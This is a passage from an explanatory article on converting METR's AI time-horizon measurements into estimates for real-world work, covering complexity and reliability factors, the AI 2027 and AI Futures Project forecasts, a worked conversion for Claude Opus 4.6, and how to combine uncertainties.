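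A growing gap matters much more. If the test horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the real horizon every five, C nearly doubles each year, so a C of 11 becomes 21 after one year and 40 after two.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough test. The internal 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 months between March and October if the slope is fixed at 0.6, the same rate that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tasks, and every five months if each month has its own slope. The separately fitted curves also support Naam's view that the gap is widening at 80% success, since they show the 80% horizon rising only from 13 to 16 minutes since March. But neither group of tasks is near that length, and fitting the same success rates with the fixed slope gives an almost fourfold increase. The evidence for a widening gap is therefore much weaker at 50% success than at 80%, and changes in delegation could have raised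 or lowered either estimate.

The merge study doesn't settle the question either. Maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than automatic scores. METR treats these results as weak evidence that progress is slower on mergeable work.

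A constant factor is easiest to justify when it only converts between units, such as contractor time and maintainer time. If maintainers are always ten times faster than contractors, dividing every horizon by ten leaves the doubling time unchanged. A constant factor is wrong if the error depends on task length. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have used stronger people to time its harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short and could change the doubling time. Familiarity may also matter less on long projects, as in the eight-hour example, so the context factor would shrink as horizons grow. Forecasters sometimes adjust for codebase size as well, which can also vary by project.

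Training could widen or narrow the gap. Kwa points out that developers can train models on any task a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to write gradable tasks that are more realistic than the developers' own, which is hard. Kwa also accepts that METR's choice of tasks may be biased, because it tends to write tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. If developers keep concentrating on checkable work, horizons on test tasks could grow faster than horizons on other work.

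On the other hand, developers can train models to meet reviewers' standards once they know them. In the merge study, Claude Opus 4 passed review about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now due to poor code quality rather than broken code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. A gap with one specific cause could close quickly. If poor perception holds models back on visual computer use, better perception might remove much of the 40- to 100-fold difference within a few model releases, and an analyst who kept using the old factor would badly underestimate the new models.

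No fixed factor is safe to use for projects that last months. METR's tasks are all self-contained, and none requires an agent to exchange messages with a person, but most human projects of that length involve other people. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It might mean that an AI system can do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project without any. The test tasks don't distinguish between the two, so the data can't be used to estimate a value of C that would convert one into the other.

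## How timeline models use the adjustments

In a timeline model, the forecaster starts from the horizon of today's best AI system, assumes a growth rate, and calculates when the horizon will reach the length that a milestone requires. Adjustments for elicitation, reliability and task complexity can be applied to either the starting horizon or the required one.

### Lowering today's horizon or raising the required one

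If the horizon doubles every D months, then

months to the milestone = D × log₂(required horizon ÷ effective horizon)

Replacing the effective horizon with its formula gives

months to the milestone = D × log₂(L × R × C ÷ (H × E))

Here H is the measured 50% horizon, and L is the horizon required on real work at the required success rate. Only the ratio L/H matters, so dividing H by ten or multiplying L by ten adds the same 3.3 doublings.

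Suppose the best system has an 80% horizon of one hour on test tasks, and a milestone requires 160 hours on real work at the same success rate. Suppose also that real work shortens the horizon by a factor of ten, and that horizons double every four months. One forecaster lowers today's horizon to six minutes, and another raises the requirement to 1,600 hours. Both need a 1,600-fold increase, which takes about 43 months. A third forecaster does both, which counts the adjustment twice, and gets 56 months. This mistake is easy to make when the two horizons come from different people, because a published requirement may already include the adjustment.

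Lowering today's horizon and raising the requirement are no longer equivalent if the growth rate depends on the horizon. Suppose each doubling takes four months until the horizon reaches eight hours, and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Today's horizon is one hour, the requirement is 128 hours, and C is eight, or three doublings. Lowering today's horizon adds three four-month doublings at the start, for a total wait of about 36 months. Raising the requirement adds three shorter doublings at the end, for a total of about 31 months. The right choice depends on whether growth speeds up once systems can do eight-hour test tasks or once they can do eight-hour jobs.

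A changing C also breaks the equivalence, because the forecaster then needs separate growth rates for test tasks and real work.

### The one-month requirement

METR's original extrapolation required a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives METR's two reasons for this choice. The first is that an AI system that beats most experts who have a month to work should be able to write large applications and make scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees take roughly a month to become useful, so such a system could pick up context on the job. The 2019–2025 trend reaches one month in 2030, and the faster 2024–2025 trend reaches it in 2027.

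The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that any particular task length marks human-level ability. People handle long projects by planning, remembering and dividing the work, and someone who can do this for a year can probably do it for ten. As a result, the task lengths the group requires for human-level ability vary enormously.

### AI 2027: the time-horizon method

*AI 2027* is the group's month-by-month story, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Its dates are based on Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast of when a leading company would have a superhuman coder.

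Their first method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and doubles it every 4.5 months. Because the starting horizon is already at 80% reliability, the method needs no further adjustment for reliability.

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, measured by how long the best people take. Lifland then converted this to ten years on METR's scale, a factor of 20, because METR's tasks lack many difficulties of real projects, especially poor feedback, and because the people METR timed were neither the best available nor familiar with the code. Lifland also noted two reasons for a smaller factor: familiarity matters less on long projects, and some of METR's scoring is unrealistically strict. Lifland gave no calculation deriving the factor of 20 from these considerations.

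Jurkovic required only 1.5 months on METR's scale, partly because METR's own human participants had a horizon of just 90 minutes.

The table shows what the central values imply, before any allowance for cost, speed or AI's help with research.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required 80% horizon | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| 80% interval | 1 month to 1,200 years | 16 hours to 2 years |
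| Doublings from 15 minutes | 16 | 10 |
| Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 45 months |
| Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 37 months | 29 months |

The upper bound is as high as 1,200 years because Lifland was unsure how well METR's tasks represent real work. He thought a few months of real work might correspond to centuries on METR's scale.

A working year here is 2,000 hours, and a working month is 160 hours. Counting every hour of a calendar month would make the required horizon 4.5 times too long and add almost ten months to the time needed to reach it. If today's horizon has already been shortened to allow for unfamiliar code, it should be compared with Lifland's six months, because the ten years already include that allowance.

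The last row of the table assumes superexponential growth, in which doublings get faster. Lifland gave this a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

The total never exceeds 10T, which is 45 months here, however large n gets, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028. Lifland's factor of 20 delays the milestone by 19 months under steady growth, but by less than five under superexponential growth. The assumed shape of the curve therefore matters more than the whole adjustment for real work.

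Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the system 30 times faster and cheaper, subtracted about a month for the lead of unreleased models, and assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. Both got a median of 2027.

### Adding the gaps in months

Lifland preferred the second method because it estimates each difficulty of real work separately instead of combining them in one required horizon. The method starts when an AI system scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, which the forecasters thought was about what the best person could achieve in eight hours per task. They estimated that such a system would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours.

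The first step is to lengthen that horizon to roughly the length of the easier large coding projects. The forecasters' ranges centre on about 90 hours, five doublings away, and they expected doublings to take about three months by then. That makes 15 months, close to their simulation results of 18 and 16 months. They then added a gap for each remaining difficulty. The table gives the median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 rate, alongside those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project.

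| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer horizon | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised work inside AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The four gaps, from large codebases to specialised work, serve the same purpose as C. They add up to 12 months for Lifland, eight for Jurkovic and 34 for FutureSearch. At three months per doubling, Lifland's total corresponds to a factor of 16, close to the factor of 20 in the first method. Jurkovic's total corresponds to a factor of about six, and FutureSearch's to more than 2,000.

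FutureSearch's factor is probably misleading because some of the months it includes are for collecting training data. That delay does not measure how hard the tasks are, and it would not necessarily shrink if horizons started doubling faster. A delay in months can be converted into a horizon multiplier, or the reverse, only when the extra time is spent on the same kind of progress that lengthens the horizon.

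### From lines of code to three months

Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate for large codebases is the most explicit gap calculation. They measured size by the lines of code a task changes and by the total lines in the files it changes.

1. A typical RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines in files totalling 500.
2. On METR's tasks, both measures seemed to grow in proportion to task length. A month is 20 times as long as eight hours, and the forecasters put a one-month task at about 10,000 changed lines in files totalling 20,000.
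3. Their milestone for large codebases was 20,000 changed lines in files totalling 500,000. That is twice as many changed lines and 25 times as much code in the files.
4. Lifland considered the changed lines more important, and treated the combination as a fourfold increase in overall size.
5. A fourfold increase is two doublings, or six months at three months each.
6. Lifland halved this to three months, because code size should grow faster when nothing else about the tasks is getting harder.

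The second step contains an arithmetic error. Multiplying 250 and 500 by 20 gives 5,000 and 10,000, half the totals in the forecast. Correcting the error would add one doubling and lengthen the gap to 4.5 months.

The fourth step is a judgement about how to weigh the two measures. The gap would be 1.5 months if only changed lines mattered and seven months if only file size mattered. Lifland's range of half a month to 18 months covers both. The line counts seem a reasonable starting point, but the three-month figure depends just as much on the weighting and the final halving.

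Jurkovic's estimate of the feedback gap also starts from data. Best-of-k sampling on RE-Bench gave a benefit worth four to eight months of progress. Jurkovic took this to be about a third of the problem, which suggests a total gap of 12 to 24 months. Half of that might already have closed by the time a system could do very long tasks, leaving six to 12 months. Jurkovic also compared METR's messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks under an hour, models reached the same success rate 15 months later on the messier ones than on the cleaner ones, and on longer tasks the lag was seven months. Jurkovic chose a median of three months, shorter than any of these estimates, because he hoped that training on easily checked tasks would carry over to vaguer ones.

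### Why FutureSearch expected longer gaps

Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, explained where the group disagreed with Lifland and Jurkovic. The group accepted the starting point and most of the method, but its overall median was 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

The biggest disagreement was over missing feedback. Current training depends on quick signals such as unit tests and human ratings. If a project takes a person six months, Schwarz doubted that researchers could produce the training examples or check the results much faster than that. Lifland and Jurkovic expected skills learned on short tasks to transfer well to long ones, which would weaken this argument.

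On codebases, FutureSearch doubted that a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line program was just a larger version of a small change, and thought it might require new training methods and artificial examples of good large changes. They also expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, well below the 50-fold trend Epoch AI had measured. Their main worry about the unknown gaps was coordination, since a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, divide the work and combine the results.

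Schwarz mentions that Peter Wildeford and Scott Alexander, by contrast, thought METR's trend could understate the pace of progress, partly because OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. That is a reason to assume a shorter doubling time, but it doesn't settle how large the adjustments for real work should be.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast's two methods. The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

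titotal's objection to superexponential growth bears most directly on the adjustments. Under the 10% rule, even a starting horizon of one second instead of 15 minutes would delay Lifland's ten-year requirement by only about five months. A formula that hardly responds to a 900-fold change in ability can't tell a forecaster much about whether C should be five or 50.

Lifland answered that the probability of superexponential growth should depend on the starting horizon, so a forecaster who assumes a much shorter horizon should also think it less likely that doublings are already speeding up. In May 2025 Lifland had replaced the single probability with a schedule in which superexponential growth becomes more likely as horizons lengthen. This schedule fixes part of the problem, but under it, lowering today's horizon and raising the requirement no longer give the same date.

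In their reply, the authors said they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. Their main argument is that an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. They also argue that a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, account for most of the difference between 1,000-year and 2,000-year tasks, while going from one minute to two takes more specialised knowledge.

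The infinite-horizon argument depends on the definition of a horizon. Under METR's definition, a system that beats every human on 100-year tasks but succeeds on only 30% of them has a 50% horizon below 100 years. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged this in the original forecast. The argument from general skills seems stronger, but it doesn't determine when doublings should speed up or by how much. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described the original 10% as a crude choice that had seemed roughly reasonable.

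titotal also showed that many different curves fit METR's past data and then diverge widely. The authors agreed. This matters for the adjustments because each curve puts a different price, in months, on the same factor.

The most consequential mistake was a bug that made AI speed up research too much in the years before the superhuman coder. Fixing it delayed Lifland's median by nine months. With all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted, the median from the first method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Most of that change came from how the forecasters modelled AI's contribution to research, so it is little evidence of whether their conversion from test tasks to real work was right.

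### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the forecast with a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its first milestone is the automated coder, a system that could replace a project's entire coding staff. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which also had to match 30 copies of every engineer, each working 30 times faster.

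The new model links horizons to effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by improvements in algorithms. If investment slows, horizons grow more slowly, and if AI speeds up research, they grow faster. The forecaster chooses a required 80% horizon and a factor d, which is the effort that each doubling takes relative to the one before. With g as the effort for the first doubling, measured in tenfold increases in effective compute, n doublings take

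g × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d)

If d is 1, every doubling takes the same effort and the total is g × n. If d is below 1, each doubling takes less effort than the last and the total has a limit, as in AI 2027.

Lifland sets the required horizon at about 125 years and gives a 90% probability that d is below 1. To set d, Lifland first judged how hard various jumps in task length would be, such as from one minute to five minutes and from 100 years to 500 years, without looking at what those judgements implied for the forecast. Lifland then fitted the curve to the judgements and gave a little weight to the past data.

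A simplified calculation shows how the two choices interact. It starts from METR's original 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that effective compute grows at a constant rate.

| Required 80% horizon | d = 1 | d = 0.95 | d = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 34 months | 28 months | 24 months |
| 125 years | 76 months | 50 months | 35 months |

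The longer requirement adds three and a half years if doublings are steady, but less than one year if d is 0.9. In the full model, changing d alone moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to about 2050.

The growth curve and the required horizon aren't really independent. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that exponential growth was more natural and that an 80% horizon of one month might already be enough for a superhuman coder. One of the model's authors replied that combining exponential growth with a lower requirement was reasonable. A 125-year requirement makes most sense for someone who expects horizons to grow faster than exponentially. Combining that requirement with exponential growth can produce a very late date that neither of them would endorse.

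Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, compared superexponential and exponential horizon growth with other parameters fixed. The automated coder arrived in 2029 with superexponential growth and in 2034 with exponential growth. With exponential growth at the recent doubling time of about four months, it arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo doubted that the other parameters should stay fixed, because changing the curve also changes what a given horizon means.

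The model has no elicitation boost. Another reader suggested that better scaffolds should lower the required horizon, and an author agreed that a small reduction would be reasonable. The author had left the reduction out because METR's tests of products such as Claude Code made the effect look too small to prioritise.

The new model's date for the superhuman coder was about five years later than the old model's date under superexponential growth. Changes to parameters, mostly those that govern the horizon, accounted for only about one year of the difference. Two years came from a smaller speed-up by AI before the milestone, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from counting the computing power that experiments use.

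### Replacing horizons with uplift and revenue

Lifland told AXRP that people disagree wildly about which horizon an automated coder needs, and that he hoped to rely more on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. In 2026 the group added forecasts based on coding uplift and on AI companies' revenue to its horizon-based forecast. It now combines all three and gives uplift the most weight.

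The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling engineers' speed, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 21 months

An uplift measured on real projects already reflects the tools people use, the failures they have to fix and how messy actual codebases are. It therefore needs no separate values for E, R and C, which is its main attraction.

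Uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average of about four in April 2026, while METR found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study and considered those figures too low. Starting from 4 would shorten the wait to 13 months, and starting from 1.2 would lengthen it to 33. This 20-month range is much narrower than the two decades that d can add to a forecast based on horizons. Better measurements may be hard to get because many developers no longer want to work without AI for a study.

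The revenue method relates a leading company's revenue to its models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend that relation to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an automated coder. This method also avoids converting test tasks into real work. However, revenue also depends on prices and the share of computing power that goes to customers, and the revenue target is a guess.

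METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model and uses deliberately conservative assumptions. It predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032, a stricter milestone than automating coding alone.

### Which inputs rest on data

Measurements support the original AI 2027 forecast's starting point and recent growth rate much better than its conversion to real work.

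| Input | Central value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | Judgement between measured trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
| From 60% to 80% success | Factor of 3.5 | Guess, close to what the logistic curve gives |
| From real work to METR's scale | Factor of 20 | Judgement, with some evidence on familiarity with code |
| Large codebases | 3 months | Rough line counts, then judgement |
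| Missing feedback | 3 to 6 months | Partial data, then judgement |
| Connected projects, specialised work and unknown gaps | 5 to 9 months | Judgement |
| Reduction in each successive doubling | 10% | Judgement |

The measured inputs are also uncertain. Lifland and Jurkovic assigned no uncertainty to the 15-minute horizon, although a factor-of-two error would move the date by 4.5 months under steady growth. METR also found that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

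### How the forecasts have fared

At one doubling every 4.5 months, the 80% horizon should have reached about 51 minutes by November 2025. METR's published figure for Claude Opus 4.5 that month was 27 minutes, which made the forecast look too fast. Slower growth in 80% horizons accounted for 0.6 years of the delay in the December 2025 model.

Part of that shortfall probably came from the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. Zhao's later fit on version 1.1 of the tasks put Opus 4.5 at 52 minutes, almost exactly on the forecast. By May 2026 the forecast implied a little over two hours, and Naam reads four hours from METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview. These comparisons are rough because the task suite changed, but they don't suggest that the original doubling time was too optimistic.

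Other forecasters have been too cautious. Cotra found that predictions made in early 2026 seemed much too conservative a month later. The 2019–2025 trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks by November. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but in November 2026 METR found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

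The predictions about real work look less accurate. In the first version of the time-horizon method, Lifland's most likely year for the superhuman coder was 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed on more than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The group's own 2026 review estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, though that estimate covers much more than horizons.

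Lifland had distrusted the models from the start and put the overall median at 2030, more than a year later than the second method's December 2028. By December 2025, Lifland thought the later date looked more accurate. Lifland again added time for unknown mistakes, which moved the forecast for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. That adjustment, based entirely on judgement, is larger than most of the individual gaps in the AI 2027 forecast.

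## A complete conversion with numbers and checks

Newer models have overtaken Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but few models have horizon estimates as well documented. Suppose a software company wants to know what length of task Opus 4.6 would complete 80% of the time on the company's own code, measured by the time its engineers take. The answer is about seven minutes, although the model's headline horizon is 12 hours.

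### From 12 hours to minutes

In the table, measured inputs come from running tests, inferred inputs from further calculation on test results, and assumed inputs from judgement.

| Step | Factor | Running total | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon on METR's tasks | – | 12 hours | Measured |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | × 0.64 | 7 hours 38 minutes | Inferred |
| Elicitation boost (E) | × 1.2 | 9 hours 10 minutes | Assumed |
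| Move to 80% success (R) | ÷ 6.0 | 1 hour 31 minutes | Inferred |
| Low complexity factor (C) | ÷ 5 | 18 minutes | Measured on a few tasks, assumed to carry over |
| High complexity factor, instead of the low one | ÷ 33 | 2.8 minutes | Inferred |

Even the first row is uncertain. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. The 14.5-hour figure apparently predates METR's correction of its curve fitting.

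The noise correction, from METR's March 2026 study, lowers the horizon. ErnestScribbler found that another correction to human times, accounting for failed attempts, raises horizons by 28–47%. If the two corrections simply multiplied, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 9.8–11.2 hours, most of the way back to the original figure. Nobody has fitted both together for this model, so the table uses only the noise correction. Applying only downward corrections will make the horizon too short.

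The elicitation boost of 1.2 is a guess. METR found no clear gain from running the previous model, Opus 4.5, in Claude Code, so a large boost would be hard to defend. But a company can tailor prompts and tools to its own code, which METR can't do. By the odds conversion, a boost of 1.2 corresponds to raising success from 50% to 54% on tasks at the horizon.

The 80% step uses METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 instead of the generic ratio of five. After the noise correction, METR's 80% horizon is 1 hour 16 minutes. The boost raises it to 1 hour 31 minutes, assuming that better elicitation lengthens both horizons by the same factor. The generic ratio would have given 1 hour 50 minutes.

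The noise correction changes both the 50% horizon and its ratio to the 80% horizon, so dividing the corrected 50% horizon by the uncorrected ratio of about ten gives the wrong result. Before the elicitation boost, it gives an 80% horizon of 45 minutes, while the corrected figure is 76 minutes. The later steps use METR's 80% figure and not the 50% horizon, so the first two rows of the table could be wrong by a factor of two without affecting the last three, as long as the 80% figure is right.

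Both complexity factors apply to work timed by a company's own staff. The low factor is the bottom of METR's range for familiarity with the code, and the high factor is the gap that Naam calculates from OpenAI's internal tasks. If the company had asked about self-contained jobs with thorough tests, timed by freelancers, C would be close to one and the answer would stay at about an hour and a half.

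### A check against workplace data

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range from 5 to 33 is about 13. Dividing 1 hour 31 minutes by 13 gives an effective 80% horizon of 7 minutes. The corresponding 50% horizon is 9 hours 10 minutes divided by 13, or about 43 minutes.

We can check this against records of real work. With a 43-minute horizon and the typical slope of 0.6 per doubling, the success curve predicts 23% success on tasks of two to four hours and 14% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on 23% and 13% of tasks of those lengths in March 2026, a month after Opus 4.6 came out.

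The match is closer than this method can be expected to produce. OpenAI's agents ran on different models, and Naam's factor of 33 depends on later data from the same company, so the test isn't fully independent. It still helps to estimate C. The curve would have predicted 41% success on the shorter group of tasks with a factor of 5, and 12% with a factor of 33. If Opus 4.6 was roughly as good as the models OpenAI was using, both ends of the range look wrong, and a value between 10 and 15 looks about right.

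### Converting factors into months

Any factor can be expressed as the time that the trend takes to make up for it:

months = log₂(factor) × doubling time

A tenfold adjustment is 3.32 doublings. That equals 12 months of progress at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, which Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's newer suite, or 23 months at the older doubling time of seven months.

| Adjustment to Opus 4.6 | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
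| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise correction | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Elicitation boost | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| 50% to 80% success | 9.3 | 18 |
| Complexity factor of 5 | 8.4 | 16 |
| Complexity factor of 33 | 18 | 35 |
| Total with the low factor | 19 | 37 |
| Total with the high factor | 29 | 56 |

The totals are the wait until some model can complete, with 80% success, tasks on the company's code that take staff 12 hours. At the faster pace, starting from February 2026, a model would reach that level between September 2027 and July 2028. The calculation assumes that R and C stay the same for future models.

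The rate for converting a change in horizon into calendar time can itself change a lot. Lee gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, a tenfold increase in 21 months. Over the next 14 months, up to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 18-fold, a pace at which a tenfold increase takes only 11 months. Someone who used the earlier pace at the end of 2024 to convert a tenfold adjustment into a delay would have overestimated the delay by almost a factor of two.

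The error could go the other way next time. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR released version 1.1 of its suite, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of spending on computing power and can no longer grow faster than the rest. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months equals almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so there was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026. METR also saw no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles to progress over the following 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion.

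If the pace changes, the formula has to be applied separately to each period. Suppose doublings take 3.6 months for the next half year and seven months after that. The first six months cover 1.67 of the 3.32 doublings in a tenfold factor, and the remaining 1.65 take 11.6 months. The adjustment is therefore almost 18 months instead of 12.

### Combining the uncertainties

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. It is convenient to measure each uncertainty in doublings. An input that is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction has a half-range of one doubling, and if the errors are independent, then

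combined half-range = √(a² + b² + c² + …)

where a, b and c are the half-ranges of the inputs. They all have to describe the same level of confidence. The table treats each as a 95% range, although most of them are rough judgements.

| Input | Uncertain by a factor of | Half-range in doublings | Squared | Share of total variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's choice of tasks | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33% |
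| Choice of curve, with or without public tasks | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 2% |
| Noise correction | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 2% |
| Elicitation boost | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 2% |
| Complexity factor | 2.6 | 1.36 | 1.85 | 61% |

The factor of two for the choice of tasks comes from METR's description of its usual confidence intervals, applied here to the 80% horizon. The second row comes from ten noise-corrected estimates of the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6, made by fitting each of five curves with and without the public tasks. All ten lie between 61 and 90 minutes.

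The squares add up to 3.06, whose square root is 1.75 doublings, or a factor of 3.4. The effective 80% horizon is therefore about seven minutes, with a range of two to 24 minutes. At the faster pace, this uncertainty is about six months either way.

Most of the uncertainty comes from task complexity. Removing all uncertainty about the curve, the noise correction and elicitation would narrow the combined factor only from 3.4 to 3.2. Testing the model on 50 of the company's own tasks and counting the successes would be more useful, because it would replace C with a measurement.

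The ranking would be different for a 50% horizon. METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours has a half-range of 1.8 doublings, more than the 1.36 for complexity, so the choice of test tasks would contribute most of the variance. ErnestScribbler found that adding uncertainty in the human times widens such intervals by only 14%.

### When errors go together

The calculation so far treats the five errors as independent. For two inputs with half-ranges a and b, correlation adds a term:

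combined half-range = √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors, counted as positive when they push the final answer in the same direction.

The errors from the choice of tasks and from the complexity factor C could easily be correlated. If METR's suite happens to contain many of the tasks that Opus 4.6 is best at, the measured horizon is too long. The drop from test tasks to real work is then also larger for Opus 4.6 than for the models from which the analyst took C, so both errors make the effective horizon too long. With ρ at 0.5, the combined half-range rises from 1.75 to 2.1 doublings, and the range widens to 1.7–31 minutes.

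If all five errors were perfectly correlated, the half-ranges would add up to 3.15 doublings, and the range would run from 48 seconds to more than an hour. Multiplying all the pessimistic values together, and then all the optimistic ones, gives the same range. It is a useful outer limit, but it is much too wide for a 95% range unless there is a reason for every input to be wrong in the same direction.

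Some errors largely cancel. If the contractors who timed METR's tasks were unusually slow, the horizon in hours is too long. But if similarly slow contractors supplied the comparison with maintainers, C is too large by about the same factor, and dividing the horizon by C removes most of the error. Errors in the 50% horizon, H, and in R also largely cancel when both come from one fitted curve, because a curve that is too flat inflates both. Treating those errors as independent overstates the uncertainty in the result.

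For a forecast, the doubling time can matter more than any of the adjustments. Suppose the company wants to know when a model will have an effective 80% horizon of eight hours. Starting from seven minutes, that is 6.1 doublings away, which would take 22 months at the faster pace and 43 at the slower one. That 21-month difference is more than three times the six-month uncertainty from all five adjustments together. The company should therefore focus on improving its estimate of C when measuring today's horizon, but on the doubling time first when forecasting two or more years ahead.

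### A checklist for someone else's conversion

- Find the success rate at the start and at the end. For Opus 4.6, a starting figure of 12 hours is at 50%, and one of about 70 minutes is already at 80% and needs no division by R. If the author gives only hours, the conversion can't be checked.
- Look for the exact model, the scaffold, the token budget and the treatment of cheating. In May 2026, METR's results page covered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Anyone who quoted a horizon for one of those three at the time had taken it from another test or converted it from an index.
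- Recover the slope from the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. A ratio near five is typical. A ratio of ten may mean that the author confused the two units for the slope, or that the fitted curve is too flat. For a 99% horizon, the author also has to name the curve.
- Ask whose time defines task length, for both the measured horizon and the required one. A conversion from contractor hours to staff hours should appear once, and it should appear even when both figures are simply called "human time".
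- Write down what each factor includes and look for repeats. Common ones are a complexity factor applied to today's horizon and again to the requirement, better scaffolds added to a trend that already contains them, and a discount for unfamiliar code on top of a factor that came from real workplace tasks. Check for missing upward corrections too.
- Compare every horizon with the longest task in the test. One of the 30-hour tasks at the top of METR's version 1.1 is to fix the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip. Lee projects horizons of a month, or 160 working hours, for 2028 if the slower trend continues, and that is more than five times as long as anything in the suite. METR pays the people it times at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Until someone runs such tests, a horizon of a month or more is a projection of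 the trend, and the author should present it as one.
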